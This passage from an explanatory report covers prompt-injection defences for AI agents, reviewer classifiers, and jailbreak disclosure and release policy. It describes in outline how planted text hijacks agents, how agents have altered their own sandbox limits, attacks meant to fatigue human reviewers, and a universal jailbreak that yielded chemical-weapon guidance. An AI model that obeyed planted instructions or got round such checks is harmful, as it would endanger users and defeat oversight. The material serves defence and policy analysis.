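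Someone also has to write rules that cover the possible harms. Each CaMeL rule applies to one tool call as it happens, so it can't easily express a requirement about a whole task, such as that the agent must eventually close every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. Their software works out the orders in which the plan's steps could happen and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of the problem and tries to repair the plan. This avoids running part of a task that the interpreter would later block, but the software simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

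Strict rules can block legitimate work. An example rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. That would stop an attacker from redirecting money, but also stop the agent from paying an ordinary bill that arrived by email. Some tasks don't suit CaMeL at all. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the planning model can't write the steps without reading the email.

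### What CaMeL costs

*CapLite* (2026) presents a rival defence and compares it with CaMeL and three other systems, using 929 attacks on each of 15 models. The completion rate for CaMeL in the table is calculated from the paper's figures for tokens and tasks completed per token.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens used per attempt at a task |
|---|---|---|---|
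| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | About 27% | 93,700 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |

CaMeL stopped all but 0.14% of the attacks, but it used more than three times the 28,000 tokens that an undefended agent needed. Extra tokens take longer to produce, and customers of AI services usually pay by the token. The three defences that allowed the agent to complete the most tasks also let through the most attacks.

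The low completion rates are probably due in large part to the models. CapLite's designers built it for agents that run on small models, which are likely to write worse plans than frontier models. The designers also had an interest in the result, and CapLite's score of zero comes from only one collection of attacks.

An outside test also found that CaMeL was secure but not very useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) first used cases from an existing benchmark, where no attack succeeded even without a defence because the agent ran on a recent model. It then tested newly generated cases. Attacks succeeded in 17.5% of these without a defence and in 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL. With another defence, PromptArmor, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases and the agent completed 90% of its tasks, which shows that it was capable of most of them.

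These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests there were only 40 new cases. CaMeL would then have let through one attack and PromptArmor three, which is too small a difference to show that CaMeL is safer. The difference in completed tasks is much too large to be due to chance.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of usefulness from adding CaMeL as "comparatively modest" on the AgentDojo benchmark. The loss evidently varies a lot with the tasks and the planning model, so a company would have to measure it on its own work.

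### Simpler rules for agents

Developers can limit an agent without rebuilding it around two models. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties: the agent processes untrusted input, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate with the outside. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent or another reliable check must be in place.

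Unlike Willison's "lethal trifecta", the rule also covers agents that can change things. Meta applies it to an email assistant that has all three properties. The developer could let the assistant read only email from trusted senders, give it no access to private data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

The last option might not have stopped the resignation letter, because the user's chief executive would probably be on any list of trusted recipients.

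Meta acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, and that some popular uses will be hard to fit within it, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports stronger criticism from Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security. Fogel thinks both Meta's rule and Willison's help reduce damage but are not complete defences, and says researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the properties.

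Least privilege, an older security principle, means giving a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies it to an agent that a developer has asked to fix a bug. Text planted in the code contains instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The agent has permission to propose a change but not to add it to the product, and the code repository enforces its own rules against unsafe packages. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but these limits keep the harm from reaching the product.

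David C reports a stricter version from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do. The rule is attractively simple, but taken literally it would stop an assistant from reading a meeting request and then checking the user's private calendar for a free hour.

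Isolation confines the agent to a sandbox, where it can reach only chosen files and network addresses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability, and notes that any task needing wider network access breaks the isolation. The agent must also be unable to change the sandbox's limits. Fogel describes attacks in which the agent's own output changed those limits, and others in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it included the ones the attack needed.

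### Whether people read what they approve

Many of these rules leave the hard cases to the user, who has to approve or refuse an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people do this. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

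The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces approval requests. But the stakes were low throughout, so they don't easily explain the decline within sessions. Fatigue is a likely cause, although the people who got through 50 requests may have been less careful to begin with.

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. This rate is not very informative by itself, since most requests are harmless. It is more informative that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval requests turned off.

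Some users would miss a dangerous action even if they read every approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved an agent with automatic approval, and 31 involved a request that did not explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

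*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a related problem in a controlled study of 36 people supervising an agent on programming tasks. Participants who missed a hidden defect were often highly confident. The study examined faulty work rather than attacks, but a hijacked agent can also produce work that appears correct.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action a person is asked to approve may not include the information they need to judge it. In the CaMeL example, the wrong address might look plausible. The user would be much more likely to notice the error if the request also showed where the address came from, which CaMeL's labels already record.

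Developers can also ask for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of safeguards in OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined the riskiest tasks. But making fewer requests won't help if attackers learn to manipulate them. The same document reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

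### Using a classifier instead of a person

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a classifier review the agent's riskier actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the documents the agent has read or its reasons for acting. Planted instructions in a document therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent can't use its reasoning to persuade the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

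In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it blocked 83%. When it missed one, the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Auto mode also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but these mistakes do little harm because the agent can usually find another way to proceed.

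Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic hired, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This shows little about auto mode, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

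The attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and were not adapted to either reviewer, so a persistent attacker might do better.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. OpenAI also uses a system-level check, called Safe Url, which looks for information from a conversation that is about to go to a third party and either asks the user about the transfer or blocks it.

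### Training or guarantees

The evidence for training is that attacks now succeed less often. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for ignoring instructions planted in simulated web pages. In November 2025, it tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per scenario. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 13.8% against Sonnet 4.5. Better classifiers and other safeguards then cut the rate for Opus 4.5 to 1.4%, so even in this test, protections around the model accounted for much of the improvement. Rates have since fallen further, to nearly zero on some browser tests.

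Critics reply that an attacker can use the same attack on many people or retry it against one target. If an attack works on 0.1% of assistants and the attacker emails it to a million users, it will succeed against about 1,000 assistants. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, so a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

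The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more weight on design. In December 2025, David C argued for safeguards that do not rely on a language model, and advised buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports on interim advice the agency issued in August 2026, after several incidents with AI agents. The agency advises organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model. For riskier uses, it recommends running agents in sandboxes, blocking network connections by default, giving each agent its own short-lived credentials and being able to stop it immediately. It also warns that an agent might escape its sandbox.

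OpenAI has argued for both approaches. In December 2025, it wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees "challenging", and emphasised retraining the Atlas agent against new attacks. In its August 2026 guide for businesses, it calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and says that untrusted text must not be able to authorise a consequential action. The difference may reflect the audience more than a change of mind, since a business can restrict an agent to one job more easily than OpenAI can restrict a browser that people use for many tasks. The guide also warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less supervised tools.

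Nikolaou and colleagues, like CapLite's designers, want enforceable rules on what an agent does, so that security doesn't depend on the model resisting every attack. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputes the need for protection outside the model, and they differ mainly over the final check. Anthropic lets a classifier approve most of the riskier actions, while OpenAI advises in its guide never to rely on a reviewing model alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically.

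OpenAI's guide has the better argument about payments, deletions and transfers of private data, because an error there may be impossible to undo. Applying guarantees to everything an agent does seems too restrictive for now, because agents using CaMeL completed less than a third of their tasks in both 2026 tests. A hard limit on a few irreversible actions would interfere with far less of an agent's work.

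David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after combining the available defences, it may not be a good use for a language model. He fears that developers will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but had no protection against it. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults.

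## How findings are disclosed and used in release decisions

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it to the company that makes the software and agrees not to publish for a set period, often a few months. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the company time to fix the flaw and protect its customers, while the deadline makes it hard for the company to suppress the report. When a flaw affects several companies, a neutral organisation can deal with all of them at once. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has done this since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, want something similar for jailbreaks.

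### Why jailbreaks fit this procedure poorly

A software bug is usually in particular lines of code, and a patch removes it. A developer can train a classifier to block a jailbreak, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but a variation of the same idea may still work. This makes it unclear when the developer has fixed the flaw, and so when the finder may publish.

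A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls such flaws "transferable" and reports that researchers often tell only one developer, which leaves the others exposed. The May 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on disclosure policy, likewise treats universal jailbreaks as a coordination problem rather than one vendor's bug. Waiting for a fix before publishing doesn't help much if one of the affected models has open weights.

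A jailbreak report can itself be dangerous, because to prove that the jailbreak works on questions about biological weapons, the finder has to show the model's answers. Accurate instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak, whereas a software bug report is much less useful to attackers once customers have installed the patch.

### Two proposals from 2025

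*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 34-author paper summarised by Longpre and Appel, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws. The form would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, it should also state how often bad answers appear, since a single one might be a fluke. Developers would set up a proper reporting channel in place of an email address, accept anonymous reports, and pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws.

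The paper's most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services and the makers of applications built on the model. An outsider can't easily reach all of them alone, because companies often build a model into a product without announcing which one they used. The center would also decide how long to keep sensitive flaws from the public.

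Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute were more cautious in a joint post of September 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they welcomed bounties for safeguard bypasses, their term for jailbreaks, and recommended a clear scope, an internal review before launch, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting through reports takes a lot of work and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they wanted developers to have mature security processes first, since a company without them might mishandle the reports it receives.

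The two agencies left open how to judge a bypass's severity without knowing where people will use the model, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models. A coordination centre would help with attacks that affect several companies. Judging severity is harder, and it became a practical dispute in 2026.

In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it a concrete first step, but it works only if developers choose to take part.

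### What developers will accept

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. A later version of the study, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compares these policies with 320 recorded incidents and 260 academic articles.

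The best-known developers run bug bounty programmes, but most of the money is for ordinary software flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that in November OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than fourfold on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. Exceptional ones still earn up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

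Someone who gets ChatGPT to explain how to make a weapon can't claim that reward. OpenAI has a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities, including text that reliably hijacks a user's agent or makes it leak data. But ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* notes that jailbreaks are out of scope there too, and that OpenAI runs private campaigns for some other issues. The table combines these reports with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's survey of the field in August 2026.

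| Programme | What it accepts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Flaws in its software | Up to $172,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Agent hijacking, data leaks and other abuse | Excludes jailbreaks |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, weapons | Jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics | Acceptance into the programme and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with hacking | Open to anyone, unpaid, no non-disclosure agreement |
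| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Ordinary security flaws, where a programme exists | Excludes jailbreaks |

SpaceXAI tells people to email reports about its models to a safety address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. That is one person's experience, and Gleave has an interest in the subject because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But the exclusions in the table come from the companies' published rules.

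Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both are partly right. Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique in less than three weeks, so a report can lead to a quick fix, but no developer has found a fix for jailbreaks in general.

### Legal protection for testers

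Trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, even if the tester means to report the answers. Longpre and Appel note that terms may also forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which testers often need. They want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against anyone who followed the published rules for testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that many programmes offering this protection exclude jailbreaks, so it may not cover them.

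A developer's promise also can't bind a prosecutor, or another company whose systems the tester reaches during a test. Only legislation can offer wider protection. The March 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse* reports that the British government was working out the scope of a statutory defence for legitimate security researchers under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the country's main law against hacking. Such a defence would matter most to people who test agents and products, because they may enter accounts or computers. Typing a question into a chatbot is much less likely to count as hacking, so someone who only tests refusals mainly risks losing their account and facing a breach-of-contract claim.

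Getting a company's permission in advance removes most of the uncertainty for researchers. Less than a month after Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its bounty rules, OpenAI announced in *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* that it was inviting Cathedral's researchers to attack OpenAI's systems alongside its staff.

### Whether to publish

The case for publishing findings is that outsiders otherwise cannot check developers' claims about them. Developers grade the jailbreaks they receive, often by unpublished criteria, and like to announce that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers a reason to understate what testers find. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)" without its consent, and OpenAI's nondisclosure rule covers all prompts, findings and communications.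 A customer or government could then see no reported failures and wrongly conclude that there had been none.

Published results have shown some defences and models to be less secure than other tests suggested. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in earlier tests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

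The case against publishing is strongest for the text of an attack. If a jailbreak were made public, other people would need only minutes to use what took the UK institute's experts hours to invent, and a single working text is enough for an attacker. Readers can judge a safeguard's reliability from the success rate and the test conditions, without seeing the text.

Most compromises on disclosure publish an attack's results but withhold the details needed to repeat it. Gray Swan publishes success rates and keeps most of the attack texts private. Timm and colleagues printed shortened transcripts and gave the full ones only to the companies whose models had failed. Researchers who extracted training data and whole books from models gave developers 90 days' notice before publishing. Withholding details prevents other researchers from repeating the test, so they have to trust the testers instead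 of the developer. Gray Swan also gives the full material to a government institute, which at least lets someone without a product to sell check it.

Non-disclosure agreements could follow the same division. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let these agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could still describe their work in general terms after the developer fixes the flaw or a set period passes, and could warn governments and other affected developers at any time. This seems clearly better than indefinite silence, because it protects the information an attacker would need while letting the public learn that a safeguard had failed and how long the developer took to repair it.

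Too much secrecy can also backfire. Anthropic has warned that someone who finds a jailbreak may sell it if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it. Others post jailbreaks on social media before anyone can fix them.

### A safety case for safeguards

A developer who knows that experts can break a safeguard in seven hours still has to decide whether to release the model. The developer can justify a release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the simpler kind, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

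In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of them from the UK institute, work through the second kind for an imaginary developer. They consider novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts first write a set of requests that such a person would make. A red team then tries to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after each hour of work. Responses score higher the closer they are to what the unprotected model would have given. Banning testers would slow the test, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time a real user would need to get a new account. A second team measures that time separately.

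The result is a curve, E(r), the time someone must spend evading safeguards to get r useful answers. The developer converts it into an estimate of harm. The expected damage per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage if one succeeds, f(t) describes how long people persist, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. Safeguards enter through p. If a person makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days on an unprotected model and r/Q + E(r) days on a protected one. The model assumes that the chance of success after those r answers is the same in both cases, so safeguards help only by making people give up sooner.

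As a hypothetical example, suppose people make ten attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of success if it lasts at least 30 days with the unprotected model and no chance if it is shorter. If half of the people persist for 30 days, one attempt a year succeeds on average. Now suppose safeguards add 60 days to the time needed, and only one person in ten persists for 90 days. The average falls to 0.2 successes a year. If 0.1 a year would happen without the model, the safeguards have reduced the model's contribution, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, from 0.9 to 0.1 successes a year. The developer releases the model only if this remaining risk is below a threshold set in advance.

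The calculation also shows why the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak can be a misleading measure of security. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find and then works on every request adds only seven hours to an attempt that lasts weeks, which would hardly deter anyone. The hypothetical developer therefore retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has detected. If that forced the attacker to spend another seven hours each day, 30 days of work would require 210 extra hours, or about 26 eight-hour days. Fixing jailbreaks quickly can matter more than making the first one hard to find, provided the developer detects them.

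Testing continues after release, because many more people are then looking for jailbreaks and sharing them. If the estimated risk is heading past the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily, but they show how to check whether it is fast enough. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless, but the risk takes three months to reach the threshold because people need time to carry out their plans, so the developer can respond in time. A month would be far too slow for a cyberattack that someone could finish in a day, and they leave such cases unsolved.

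They call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false. One especially doubtful assumption is that a newly released jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt, since news of an easy method could well attract more of them. The number of attempts and the chance of success without AI are expert guesses about very rare events, so the final estimate could be off by a large factor. The method is still useful because a developer who applies it has to write down which guess the release depends on.

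### Restricted release

A developer who can't make that argument for the general public may be able to make it for a few customers. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations got access through an initiative called Project Glasswing so they could look for flaws in their own products first. Willison (2026) agreed with the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

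Restricting access is a much stronger safeguard than a classifier, because outsiders can't jailbreak a model they can't access. But researchers and businesses with harmless uses also lose access, and the developer decides who gets an advantage. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June, nine weeks after the restriction began, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

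Three days after that, a single finding led Anthropic to suspend access to both models for everyone. The US government had learned of the Amazon report and applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier.

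Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new, because weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 for 19 days did little for security, since anyone who wanted this help could get it elsewhere. However, the government had no agreed scale for judging the report, and most of Anthropic's evidence came from testing done after the order.

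The severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards would settle such a case quickly. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools rates zero, whatever its other features. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would rate as serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, which is a good reason for someone else to do the grading.

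Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to tell it promptly about significant jailbreaks. Earlier access could let officials raise objections before a release instead of three days after it.

### A minimum standard

Timm and colleagues propose a rule, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, that is much easier to apply than a safety case. It says that no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a published set of techniques should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A developer can meet it with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly.

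Failing the standard shows that cheap automated testing would have revealed the problem before release. Passing is much less informative because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, and Timm and colleagues say that a model can meet it and still be insecure. If the standard had been a condition for release, it would have ruled out Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in their July 2026 form and allowed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

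### Protecting the weights

All of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND defined five levels of protection by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
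| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND expected the fifth level to take years to reach and to require help from national security agencies.

Developers describe their security only loosely in terms of RAND's levels. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically. That is close to RAND's third level, but without the harder part, protection against sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommends RAND's second level for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, and higher levels for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. These recommendations are only targets, and outsiders can't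 tell from either company's statement whether its defences would hold. More capable models also need higher levels of security, since states have more reason to steal them.

### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with adversarial attacks, to reduce serious risks, to keep the models secure and to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Companies that decline to sign it, as Meta did, must show compliance in another way.

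The code asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators in most cases and to protect weights from insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is roughly RAND's third security level. Deadlines for first reporting an incident range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. The deadline for a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, is five days.

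California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and secure their model weights. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

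The law sets no minimum for how well a safeguard must work, so a developer with a weak framework could comply by following it. It counts stolen weights as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, whereas the European code treats the theft itself as reportable. A jailbreak that a researcher finds in testing would usually not count as an incident under either system, so who hears about it still depends on private channels and non-disclosure agreements.

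### Buying time

The usual argument for safeguards is that they delay the spread of a dangerous ability while others prepare. Few people expect them to keep it out of reach for good. The UK institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. The May issue of *Policy Pulse* cites a CAISI evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, about eight months behind on hacking. On those estimates, abilities that first appeared in Mythos Preview in April 2026 would reach open models between August and December.

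A delay of a few months can help a lot in cybersecurity, because companies can fix vulnerabilities in that time, and attackers can't use a fixed vulnerability against customers who have installed the update. The same delay helps much less in biology, where vaccines, stockpiles and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA take years. Clymer and colleagues note that their calculation can also account for such preparations, which reduce either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does.

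The objection is that attackers can choose their model. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists whom one model refuses could "shop around" for another. Grok 4.5 was so easy to jailbreak that Anthropic's and OpenAI's much stronger safeguards protected the public only from capabilities that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had and Grok lacked. An equally capable open-weight model would remove even the small effort of jailbreaking Grok.

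This objection applies to abilities that several models share, but not to the newest abilities. When one developer is clearly ahead, as Anthropic said it was in hacking with Mythos, no weaker model can fully replace the leading one. Restricting the leading model therefore delays everyone's access to its new abilities until a poorly guarded model catches up.

A competitor with weak safeguards can also distort how developers measure risk. The safety case counts only the danger a model adds to what already exists, and Anthropic's severity scale compares a jailbreak with the tools already available. In the invented example, if a badly guarded competitor already made one successful attack a year possible, an equally capable new model would add almost no danger, even with no safeguards. Each developer could then use the others' failures to justify its own. A minimum standard for every company would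 take away that excuse for closed models, but not for open ones, because their users can remove the required safeguards.
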